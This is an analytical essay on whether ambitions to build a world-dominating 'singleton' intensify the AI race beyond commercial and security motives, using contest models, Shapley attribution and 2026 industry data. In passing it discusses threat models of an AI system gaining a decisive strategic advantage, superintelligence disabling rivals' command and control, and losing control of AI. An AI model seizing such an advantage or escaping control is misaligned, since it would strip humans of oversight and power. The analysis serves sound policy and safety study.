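# Whether Singleton Ambitions Add to AI Racing Beyond Commercial and Military Incentives

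## The AI race and the idea of a singleton

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to be the first to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Much of it comes from ordinary motives. Companies want customers and capital, and states want to keep up in a technology with obvious military uses. Some of the people involved also believe that a sufficiently powerful AI would let whoever built it first end the competition for good. Some of them want to be that winner, or want a party they trust to win, while others mainly want to prevent anyone else from winning. Nobody has directly measured how much these hopes and fears add to the race beyond commercial and military motives.

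### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

The term "singleton" for the imagined end state comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In set theory, a singleton is a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

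The definition doesn't specify who or what the agency is. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. (Superintelligence is Bostrom's word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.) Even a moral code could qualify, if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it. A singleton might contain many independent groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and it might do little more than guarantee security in the background. People who favour a singleton may therefore want very different things, such as rule by an elected world body or by a company's machine. A singleton could also form by agreement, without a race. A singleton *ambition* is the narrower aim of becoming, building or controlling the first singleton, whether for power or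 to make the future safe.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the companion term "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. He was thinking mainly of an AI system that gained such a lead for itself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies the term to any actor, such as a state or a company, that controls powerful AI and could use it to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.) This wider use is the relevant one for a race between human organisations.

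The advantage is a capability and the singleton is a state of the world, and several things have to happen on the way from one to the other. To begin with, one project has to pull far ahead. Bostrom's account of how that might happen, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, summarises in a review of the book, rests on a simple fraction:

growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

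Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the developers supply the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next one. Unless recalcitrance rises as quickly, growth speeds up, and a project that reached that point a few months before its rivals might soon be too far ahead for them to catch up.

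The leader then has to turn its lead into power over others. Sam Roggeveen's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, published by the Lowy Institute, quotes the technology writer Dan Wang on how people in Silicon Valley picture this. They imagine that a superintelligence might cripple an adversary's command and control through cyberattacks, or improve itself until the lab or state that controlled it had a scientific lead nobody could close. Finally, the leader has to use its position to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter for its own security. Bostrom thought that with good enough surveillance and similar tools, the resulting order might be permanently stable.

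People have doubted every one of these steps. The economist Robin Hanson, in a passage that Brundage quotes, objected that intelligence means being good at many mental tasks through many separate modules, so there is no single thing a project could improve to raise it overall. In an online discussion of the idea that Katja Grace opened with *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would have only a modest fraction of world output. He concluded that very fast change could give a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but that without such change AI was not exceptional. The leading labs now start from a much larger base, which lowers the multiple they would need, but his point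 about speed still holds.

Wang argues that Chinese labs trail American ones, but not by years, so the United States would probably lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless the advantage were decisive at once. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two requirements for superintelligence to give one state a decisive military advantage. The jump in capability would have to be extremely rapid, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere with it. Superintelligence would also have to defeat existing deterrents, which means removing a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

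A state with such an advantage may also choose not to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, a period Ben Walker recounts in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, following Bostrom's book. Some prominent people, among them John von Neumann and at times Bertrand Russell, favoured a preventive war on the Soviet Union. Washington instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, under which an international agency would have held nuclear capacity and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their veto on nuclear matters. Stalin expected the Western side to outvote him, and the plan collapsed. Walker writes that states hold back because they fear losing what they have, their own coalitions may split, and a first strike would do enormous human and moral harm. Bostrom argued that these concerns would restrain an AI system much less.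 They would still restrain people who controlled one, although the concern about harm would weaken if those people could disarm every rival without bloodshed. The American monopoly may not have been decisive, however. A participant in Grace's discussion pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and could probably have survived the loss of a few cities.

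### Why some people want one

The argument for a singleton is mostly about coordination. Suppose two developers can each either rush or take care. If both take care, each gets 3 points. If both rush, each gets 2. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each developer earns one more point by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 2 points each when they could have had 3.

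Economists and political scientists have found this structure in many places. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) reduces it to five conditions: there are several independent actors; each chooses between two courses, one of which harms the others; each gains more from the harmful course, whatever the rest do; all would be better off if everyone held back; and restraint is hard to enforce. Actors who understand the trap can still be caught in it. Among states it takes the form of the security dilemma, in which weapons that one country buys for protection look like a threat to its neighbours, who then arm too. The political scientist Robert Jervis showed that this can happen even when every state prefers peace, because no authority above them can hold them to a promise.

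A singleton would be that authority. According to Bostrom, the one ability all possible singletons share is solving global coordination problems. The first such problem on his list is the dangerous arms race, which he notes is costly even when it never leads to war. Another, which bears directly on AI, is that one state, elite group or individual might gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources. The winner might well form a singleton of its own, but Bostrom suggests that one people had set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. So a person can want a singleton because they fear races, and wanting one does not by itself show that they want power.

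Bostrom acknowledged that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes with it. When a state goes bad, other states can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example, but none of these corrections is available against a singleton. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) raises the same worry about AI. It concedes that many actors can race to the bottom, collude or deadlock, but describes a single well-aligned system as a single point of failure, with no check on it if its goals are subtly wrong. It prefers to rely on institutions that societies already use, such as regulation and reputation systems.

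The problem may also be milder than the example above suggests. Katzke and Futerman think that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In the example, this would swap the top two payoffs, making joint restraint worth 4 and rushing alone worth 3. Rushing alone is worth less because it risks war and loss of control over the AI, and it concentrates dangerous power at home. Each side then races only if it expects the other to, so reliable inspection would be enough to stop them without a world authority. This depends on whether inspection can work. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, whereas Dasdan holds that the two are inseparable and that verifying restraint would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. Developments since 2024 seem to support Dasdan on this point. According to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing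 or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), the companies that sell AI products are the same ones racing for AGI and for AI that improves itself.

### How the attempt can feed the race

A singleton would end the competition once it existed, but the race to build the first one could intensify it. A company that loses an ordinary contest loses customers, and a state loses influence, but both can try again. A party that loses to someone else's singleton may never get another chance. Rivals who believe this have reason to spend more and move faster, or to sabotage the leader.

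Bostrom warned in 2005 that creating a singleton could be costly and risky, especially if one nation or group tried it by force while its opponents still had significant power, and that trying to prevent one could be costly too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the mere possibility that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world may set off a security dilemma and an arms race. Bostrom also thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. Anyone who agrees has one more reason to compete over whose singleton it will be.

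Seeking a lead for the sake of safety can still intensify the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that the worst danger was a close race in which each side was too afraid of the other to be careful. He wanted the United States to build a comfortable lead, part of which it could later give up to work on safety. But a Chinese government that accepted his premises would have strong reason to close the gap, and closing it would create the close race he wanted to avoid.

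The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage can drive a race even if no such advantage is possible, as long as competitors think it is possible or think their rivals do. Two powers with no wish to rule the world could still race each other out of mutual suspicion. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They worry that the story could become self-fulfilling if China feels it has to respond.

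The effect may be weaker for two reasons. Some competitors may already be racing as hard as their money and computer chips allow, so a further motive would change little. A bigger prize can also come with bigger dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that AGI could bring a decisive strategic advantage but conclude that racing for it is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. A competitor persuaded by their argument would slow down while still believing in the prize. Reasoning alone therefore cannot establish how much singleton ambitions add to racing, and in some cases they might reduce it.

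### Who is competing, and for what

As of December 2026, the competitors fall into four overlapping groups. The leading American labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter scoreboard from November, calls the frontier a two-way race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions. TMTPost's August survey in Chinese, *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("four rulers, four fates"), lists four, adding xAI, which has merged with the rocket company SpaceX. Meta also competes.

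The large cloud companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Google again, own much of the computing power that AI runs on and have investments and partnerships in the field. On the Chinese side, Gul describes a changing group of dozens of developers; DeepSeek and the makers of the Qwen and Kimi models are among the best known. Some of them pursue different kinds of progress from the Americans, which Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy priorities. The governments of the United States and China make up the last group. They set the rules for the companies and have military interests of their own, and the Trump administration has declared that it wants "global AI dominance".

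These competitors would have plenty to fight over if nobody had ever thought of a singleton:

- Market share offers the labs and the Chinese developers paying users, and offers the cloud companies a way to carry their existing dominance into AI, the prospect that worries OODA Loop's *Big Tech's Budding AI Monopoly*.
- Investor returns offer founders, employees and shareholders a gain on their stakes, and the hope of those returns brings in the capital that pays for more computing power.
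- National security offers governments protection against a rival with better weapons and intelligence, as well as the influence that, according to RAND's *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership*, goes to the nation whose innovations become the global standard.

First place can be worth much more than second, even to a competitor with no ambition to dominate the world. A monopolist normally earns more than two competing firms combined, and the OECD uses this to explain why dominant firms try to buy or crush young competitors. Governments can also want a lead for limited reasons. Katzke and Futerman observed in 2024 that the prevailing view in American politics favoured preserving a general technological advantage over China, and they insisted that this need not involve a race to superintelligence.

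### Why the size of the effect matters

In August 2026 Siegler compared AI development to a motor race under a caution flag. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test them. People in the industry were talking about "pacing" the frontier, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. Anyone who wants to slow the race has to decide which of its causes to work on.

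If singleton ambitions and the fear of them add a lot to AI racing, renouncing them is a way to slow the race. If a lab or government did so and rivals could verify that it was sincere, some of the pressure on them would ease, even if commercial competition and the rivalry between Washington and Beijing continued. If the ambitions add little, renouncing them would change what leaders say but have little effect on what their organisations do. Efforts to slow the race would then be better directed at competition law, the terms on which investors supply capital, or security agreements between the two governments.

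## How to state the question so that evidence can answer it

People who say that an AI developer or a government "wants to win" can mean at least four things, and renouncing a singleton ambition would directly remove only one of them. The word "race" is equally ambiguous. Any estimate of how much singleton aims add to racing depends on which meanings the estimator picks, so the estimator should define both terms before looking at the evidence.

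### Four meanings of "wanting to win"

The ambition to create a singleton and the fear that a rival will create one often occur together. If the rival dropped out, someone moved only by fear could slow down, while someone with the ambition could pursue it unopposed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between safety and racing. It includes a trust dilemma, in which each state would stop if it could trust the other to stop, so fear alone can keep both racing.

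The ambition and the fear both depend on the factual premise that a lead will be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* lists this premise among four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. Good evidence that rivals could always catch up would weaken both the ambition and the fear, but a single lab renouncing the ambition would not change the belief behind them.

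The remaining meaning is the ordinary ambition to rank first, whether by having the best model, the largest market share or the prestige of getting there first. A developer can have this ambition without any view on whether a lead could be decisive.

It is hard to tell these motives apart in a real person. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers count somewhat against a pure singleton ambition, because a person with that ambition should be reluctant to stop while he might still achieve it. They can't show whether the two men keep racing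 out of fear of a rival's singleton or because of ordinary competition, since a universal pause would relieve both pressures. Both answers were also easy to give, because nobody expects the condition to be met.

### Four margins of race intensity

Some definitions of a race settle the question in advance. *Against racing to AGI* reserves the term for a contest over a decisive strategic advantage, arguing that a race needs a finish line and that "there is no GDP race". Katzke and Futerman hold that states have a strategic motive to race to superintelligence only if it would give a decisive military advantage and they know it. These definitions are reasonable for the arguments they serve, but if a race is by definition a contest for domination, then singleton aims and the fear of them explain all racing, and no evidence could show otherwise.

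It is more useful to ask how hard competitors push, whatever their goal. The answer has four parts, which economists would call margins: how many competitors enter, how much they spend, how fast they release systems, and how much risk they accept. A motive can change one of these without changing the others, and sometimes they move in opposite directions.

UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which every firm that joins the race leads the others to put a larger share of their resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. A motive that only led people to found new labs would therefore raise the risks that existing labs took, even if those labs had never thought about a singleton. In the same model, when only a few firms compete, giving them more resources can make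 the race safer even as spending rises, because they can then do safety work alongside capability work. By contrast, in some versions of the model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each lab devotes a smaller share of its computing power to research as more labs join, but the total risk still goes up.

The effects of singleton aims might be just as uneven. Someone who fears a rival's singleton might start a lab and then run it much like any other company, so the fear would affect entry and little else. A lab that already buys every chip it can get can't spend more out of fear, but it can still cut its testing short. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who say that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, and compare this attitude to the Cold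 War slogan "Better dead than Red". That fear could change what a government permits without raising anyone's spending. A bigger prize can also raise spending, but a study that looked only at spending would miss the change in what governments permit.

### Why the size of the effect has more than one answer

Even if two careful people agree on the terms, they could give very different figures for how much singleton ambitions add to racing and both be right. This is because of overdetermination, meaning that several causes are present and fewer would have been enough. Suppose we could score race intensity on a single scale, where zero means none of the motives operated. The numbers in this example are invented.

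| Motives present | Race intensity |
|---|---|
| Commercial only | 60 |
| Security only | 30 |
| Singleton aims only | 25 |
| Commercial and security | 75 |
| Commercial and singleton aims | 68 |
| Security and singleton aims | 45 |
| All three | 78 |

If any score above 40 counts as a race, commercial motives alone would be enough to produce one, and so would security and singleton aims together. Removing any one motive would leave the score above 40, so no single motive is necessary. Anyone who accepted only necessary causes would conclude that none of these motives caused the race.

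Removing singleton aims from the full set lowers intensity from 78 to 75. Their marginal contribution is only 3 points because the other two motives already produce most of the intensity that singleton aims would produce alone.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, gives a larger figure. It imagines the motives arriving one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. Three motives have six orders:

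| Order of arrival | Before singleton aims | After | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton, commercial, security | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Singleton, security, commercial | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Commercial, singleton, security | 60 | 68 | 8 |
| Security, singleton, commercial | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Commercial, security, singleton | 75 | 78 | 3 |
| Security, commercial, singleton | 75 | 78 | 3 |

(25 + 25 + 8 + 15 + 3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 79 ÷ 6 ≈ 13

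The same procedure assigns about 46 points to commercial motives and about 19 to security, and the three shares add up to 78. The marginal contributions, found by removing each motive by itself from the full set, are 33, 10 and 3 points, which leaves 32 of the 78 unassigned.

The 3 measures how much renouncing would help, and the 13 measures how much credit or blame is due. A campaigner who cited the 13 as the benefit of renunciation would overstate it about fourfold. If a lab leader cited the 3 as the measure of his responsibility, he would be using other people's motives as an excuse. Giving every order equal weight in the averaging is a convention, and someone with another idea of fairness could weight them differently.

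The 3-point saving also depends on what else has changed. If regulation had already removed the commercial motive, renouncing singleton aims would save 15 points (45 − 30). If a security agreement had removed the military motive instead, it would save 8 (68 − 60). Renunciation could therefore become much more useful later, even if it is barely worth pursuing today.

Order matters in Gan's model too, though the causes differ and the pattern is reversed. In his main scenario, three racing labs face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with about 4 per cent under a common rule that fixes how much of their computing power goes into research. The gap arises because the labs compete for commercial leadership and because each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. Removing the competition first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap. Averaged over both orders, removing it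 closes 65 per cent, so removing it second must close less than 40 per cent. Under a milder assumption about the danger, removing the competition closes 69 per cent of the gap if done first and 44 per cent on average, which implies only 19 per cent if done second.

These figures come from a scenario, not measurements of real labs, but the reason for the pattern applies to them too. A lab that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to every gain from speed, including the commercial prize, so the two forces amplify each other. In the invented example, the marginal figure is so low because the motives mostly substitute for each other. Nobody knows which pattern holds for singleton aims. If the hope of a decisive prize persuades investors to supply capital they would otherwise withhold, removing that hope would weaken the commercial motive too, and the marginal contribution could exceed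 the Shapley share.

The figure of 3 rests on two more assumptions. The first is that every competitor gives up its singleton aims. One lab acting alone would presumably achieve less, because in Gan's model, when a single lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. The second is that competitors give up these aims now. If nobody had ever held them, there might be fewer labs, but a company that has customers and shareholders does not close just because its founder abandons those aims.

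The hardest practical problem is that researchers can observe only the race in the last row of the first table, where all three motives are present. They have to estimate the races in the other rows from models, earlier races in which a motive was missing, and what is known about the people involved.

### The rival answers

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, gives singleton-like aims the largest role. In *Keep the Future Human* he writes that "much of what is underlying the current race" is the idea that intelligence equals power. He also accepts that money matters. Labour costs are a substantial part of a world economy of about $100 trillion, and a company whose AI could replace workers one for one might collect trillions a year. That explains why companies want AGI, but it doesn't obviously explain why some of them want to go on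 to superintelligence. Aguirre's argument is strongest on this second point. He thinks each competitor expects to be the best holder of the resulting power, with companies seeing themselves as responsible stewards and nations seeing themselves as guardians against hostile states.

Much of this is hard to check, particularly his account of what military and intelligence leaders discuss in private. He also describes "power" broadly, as control over who gets access to the benefits of superintelligence and how people use them. That could mean ruling the world or owning a very profitable monopoly. His later essay series, which he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, deals separately with races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence. Ordinary profit would explain much of the first three.

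Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, thinks ordinary motives are enough to explain the race. "For the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits," he told Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*. He said researchers follow their curiosity and don't start from a view about the future of humanity. Later that year, Fortune (2025) reported him saying that the big companies are betting on AI to replace jobs because "that's where the big money is going to be". He and Aguirre agree about the commercial prize but disagree about whether the race needs any further explanation. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, and his description may fit a large established company better than a lab whose founders set out to build AGI.

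Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a stronger reason for the same conclusion. He believes that each chief executive of the main AI companies "wants to disarm", according to Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, but that any who did so alone would fall behind competitors and then be removed by impatient investors. If he is right, replacing an ambitious leader with a modest one would change little. Similarly, in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by someone else would hit them anyway and they may as well try to win.

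Russell's evidence is what the executives have said, publicly and to him in private, as NDTV reported. They may be sincere, but a leader also looks better trapped by the market than pursuing supremacy. Pressure from investors doesn't rule out singleton aims either, since the investors may be paying for a chance at a decisive prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) combines commercial pressure with such a prize. In its model, competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it, and the prize is control of the decisive strategic advantage.

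Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on the AI Impacts blog, argues that people can race without being in a situation that rewards racing, whereas the other answers assume the two go together. Chess champions might play chess intensely at an event that only gives prizes for checkers. In her main analogy, several cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and the fact that other cities are doing this is no reason to join them.

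If Grace is right, the incentives cannot fully explain the speed, and the belief that there is a race to win is a separate cause. She says people use that belief to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on coordination because rivals seem immovably committed. *Racing to Ruin* models how such a belief can keep firms racing. In one version, two firms would each prefer to stop if the other stopped, but each thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. When they trust each other too little, both race until disaster is certain, even if both are perfectly reasonable. A rival bent on a singleton is an obvious candidate for the type that never stops, so suspecting a rival of this ambition could be enough to keep a firm racing.

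Aguirre and Russell disagree less than they seem to. Aguirre is mostly describing how much each motive contributes to racing, while Russell is predicting what would happen if one motive went away, so both could be right. Their factual dispute is over whether money alone would motivate companies to continue past AGI to superintelligence.

### Three errors to avoid

Talk about races is poor evidence of motive. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI has opposed regulation of its use of copyrighted material by warning that it would hurt America in the race with China, an argument that would suit the company whether or not anyone there believed it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage observing that many who promote the idea of a race with China stand to gain from it through investment and lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues allow that some of these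 promoters believe what they say. Actions that sacrifice an advantage are better evidence than speeches, and Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which is odd for a government that thinks the next few years will decide who rules the world.

An analyst can also count a government's wish for dominance twice, once as a national security motive and again as a singleton ambition. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. An analyst might classify that as defence or as a bid for supremacy, depending on what the commission wanted AGI for, but has to choose one. Counting it under both makes each motive seem stronger by itself but also makes each seem to add less, because removing one leaves the same wish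 counted under the other. The double counting would therefore create a false appearance of overdetermination.

The remaining error is to conclude that singleton aims have no effect on the race because they are not necessary for it. Hinton and Russell give good reasons to think that companies would race without such aims, but they do not show that the race would be the same. In the invented example, the score is 78 with those aims and 75 without them, but the total does not show whether the difference lies in entry, spending, speed or risk. Three points spread evenly over all four might hardly matter, but if all three came from a greater willingness to release a dangerous system, they could matter more than everything the commercial motive adds to spending.

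## How a bigger prize changes the effort competitors make

Nobody can observe the AI race without singleton aims, but economists can use contest models to predict how hard rivals will compete for a prize of a given size. In these models, rivals put in effort to raise their chance of winning, and they cannot recover that effort whether they win or lose. If singleton aims make winning more valuable, a contest model can estimate how much extra effort results. The estimate depends heavily on what already limits competitors' effort.

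### The Tullock contest

The most common version takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock and works like a raffle. A rival's chance of winning equals its share of all the effort made, just as someone who buys 30 of 100 tickets has a 30 per cent chance. Suppose the prize is worth V, one rival makes effort x at a cost of 1 per unit, and the others together make effort S. That rival expects to gain

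V × x ÷ (x + S) − x

One more unit of effort raises the first term by V × S ÷ (x + S)² and costs 1. The rival does best to keep adding effort until these are equal. If there are n identical rivals, they all make the same effort, so S is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Substituting these gives

effort per rival = (n − 1)V ÷ n²

total effort = (n − 1)V ÷ n

This is an equilibrium because no rival can do better by changing its own effort alone. Corchón proves in *The theory of contests* that it is the only equilibrium when the rivals are identical.

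With four rivals and a prize of 100, each makes an effort of 18.75 and the total is 75. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, so its expected net gain is 25 − 18.75 = 6.25. If the prize rises by 20 per cent to 120, effort rises by the same proportion, to 22.5 for each rival and 90 in total. So if ordinary incentives made winning worth 100 and singleton aims added 20, those aims would add 15 of the 90 units of effort.

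Tullock had political lobbying in mind, among other things, but his model applies more widely. *Strategically Equivalent Contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2012) cites work by Baye and Hoppe that identifies the conditions under which patent races have the same strategic structure as Tullock's model.

### When the extra prize does less

The 20 per cent result assumes that every unit of effort costs the same. In practice a company may use the best sites and the cheapest electricity first, then pay more for the next data centre. Suppose that cost rises with the square of effort, so that doubling effort quadruples the cost. Equilibrium effort then grows only with the square root of the prize, so a prize 20 per cent larger raises effort by about 9.5 per cent (√1.2 ≈ 1.095). Spending still rises by the full 20 per cent because each additional unit of effort costs more than the last.

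A firm limit has a stronger effect. If money, chips or power cap each of the four rivals at 15, all of them stop there, although each would like to do more. Total effort is 60 whether the prize is 100 or 120. The cap would stop mattering only if the prize fell below 80, because each rival would then choose less than 15 anyway. If the cap rose to 20, total effort would be 75 with the smaller prize and 80 with the larger one, so the larger prize would again increase effort.

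Rivals may also compete for the same limited supply of computing power. Suppose only 60 units exist and suppliers sell them to the highest bidders. A bigger prize can't increase the supply, but it can raise the price from 1.25 to 1.50 per unit. The table compares the four cases, with costs in the second case scaled so that effort starts at 75.

| Four rivals, prize rising from 100 to 120 | Total effort | Total spending |
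|---|---|---|
| Constant cost | 75 to 90 | 75 to 90 |
| Cost rising with the square of effort | 75 to 82 | 37.5 to 45 |
| Each rival capped at 15 | 60 to 60 | 60 to 60 |
| Shared supply of 60, sold to the highest bidders | 60 to 60 | 75 to 90 |

In the last case, an analyst who measured spending would conclude that the extra prize had intensified the race by a fifth, but one who counted chips in use would find no effect.

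### What limits AI developers in 2026

Chips were in short supply by the middle of 2026. In June, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) attributed the problem to shortages of memory and packaging, the step that assembles chips into usable units. Li's *AI's power crunch hits Taiwan* (2026) reported that by August capacity at Taiwan's chip foundries was tightening and prices were climbing.

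Developers also need buildings and electricity to run the chips. *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW* (2026), by the news agency ANI, reported an estimate by the brokerage Jefferies that 8.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity were operating in 2025, against demand for 21.1. Jefferies blamed shortages of labour, equipment and power. Four months later, in October, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) described projects still held up by shortages of equipment and labour, and by permit delays. *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026) covered a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 access to power, rather than chips, might be what limits AI.

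Finance seems to be the least restrictive of the three limits, at least for the largest companies. Jefferies expected the big cloud companies to raise their capital spending by 74 per cent in 2026, to $770 billion, and companies short of money could not do that. Labs that depend on outside investors may be less able to increase their spending, although investors who believed in a decisive prize might give them more money.

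None of these limits is completely rigid. According to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, AI companies are paying for their own gas turbines and small nuclear reactors. In theory, a cap's effect on spending depends on how rigid it is. Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* discusses a finding by Kaplan and Wettstein that a cap has no effect on lobbying if it only makes further spending gradually more expensive. Che and Gale had earlier shown that a rigid cap can raise lobbyists' expected total spending.

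AI in 2026 therefore looks most like the shared-supply case over months, and more like the rising-cost case over the years it takes to build power plants and factories. In both cases, a bigger prize would raise spending by more than it raised computing power. But labs can also try to get ahead in ways that no supplier limits, such as moving chips from serving customers to training, or releasing a model with less testing.

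### Why fear works like desire

So far losing has cost a rival only its effort. A developer who expects a competitor to build a singleton may think that losing would cost it far more. If L is that loss and p is the chance of winning, the developer expects

pV − (1 − p)L − x = p(V + L) − L − x

The standalone L on the right is the same whatever the developer does, so effort depends only on the sum V + L. Four rivals with a prize of 100 and a loss of 20 make the same total effort, 90, as four rivals with a prize of 120 and nothing to lose. Even if a leader is sincere in saying that he doesn't want a singleton but can't let anyone else have one, his lab has the same incentive to race as one whose leader wants a singleton as much as he wants to prevent one. The rivals who face a loss are worse off, though. Each expects to lose 12.5, while each rival with nothing to lose expects to gain 7.5.

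Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, found the same pattern in a model of employees competing for promotion. Effort depends on the spread between the winning and losing prizes, and the level of the prizes affects only whether people enter. An employee who dislikes the terms can work elsewhere, but a lab can't escape a rival's singleton by leaving the industry, so fear of losing gives it no reason to stay out.

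A belief about decisive leads could matter more than the 20 per cent example suggests, because it can widen the spread without making first place more valuable. Suppose two companies compete in a market where first place is worth 100 and second place 60. The spread is 40, and total effort is 20. If both companies become convinced that the leader will shut the other out for good, second place is worth nothing, so the spread rises to 100 and total effort to 50. An ordinary monopoly that drove the loser out of business would have the same effect, so a large spread is not proof of singleton aims.

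Fear raises the effective prize less when it concerns only some rivals. If four equal rivals each fear just one of the others, a loss of 60 if that rival wins adds only 20 to the effective prize, because extra effort reduces the chances of all three competitors and only one of them is feared. An American lab that would hate to lose to a Chinese developer but could live with losing to another American lab is in roughly this position.

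Economists who study patent races separate two similar forces, the profit incentive and the competitive threat. *Strategic R&D Policy* (Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph, 1989) uses these terms and shows that the outcome depends on which force is stronger. If every rival stopped, only the profit incentive would remain. The Tullock contest can't represent that remaining incentive, because a sole competitor wins the prize with any effort, however small.

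### When rivals value winning differently

If two rivals have different prizes, worth V₁ and V₂, Corchón's formulas give a total effort of V₁V₂ ÷ (V₁ + V₂). Suppose ordinary incentives are worth 100 to each rival and a singleton ambition adds another 100.

| Prizes | First rival's effort | Second rival's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 200 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 200 and 100 | 44 | 22 | 67 |
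| Both 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The first rival to give up its ambition lowers total effort by 33, and the second lowers it by only 17. After the first gives up, the other also reduces its effort, from 50 to 44, because its opponent has become weaker, but its chance of winning rises from a half to two-thirds. If only one rival gives up its ambition, the race therefore slows, but the rival that is still ambitious becomes more likely to win.

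These figures assume that the extra 100 comes from wanting a singleton. If each rival instead sees the other's victory as a loss of 100, neither has an ambition to give up, and total effort stays at 100 whatever they announce. Suppose one rival wants a singleton and the other only fears it. If the first gives up that ambition and the second believes it, both stakes fall to 100 and total effort falls to 50. If the second doesn't believe it, total effort falls only to 67.

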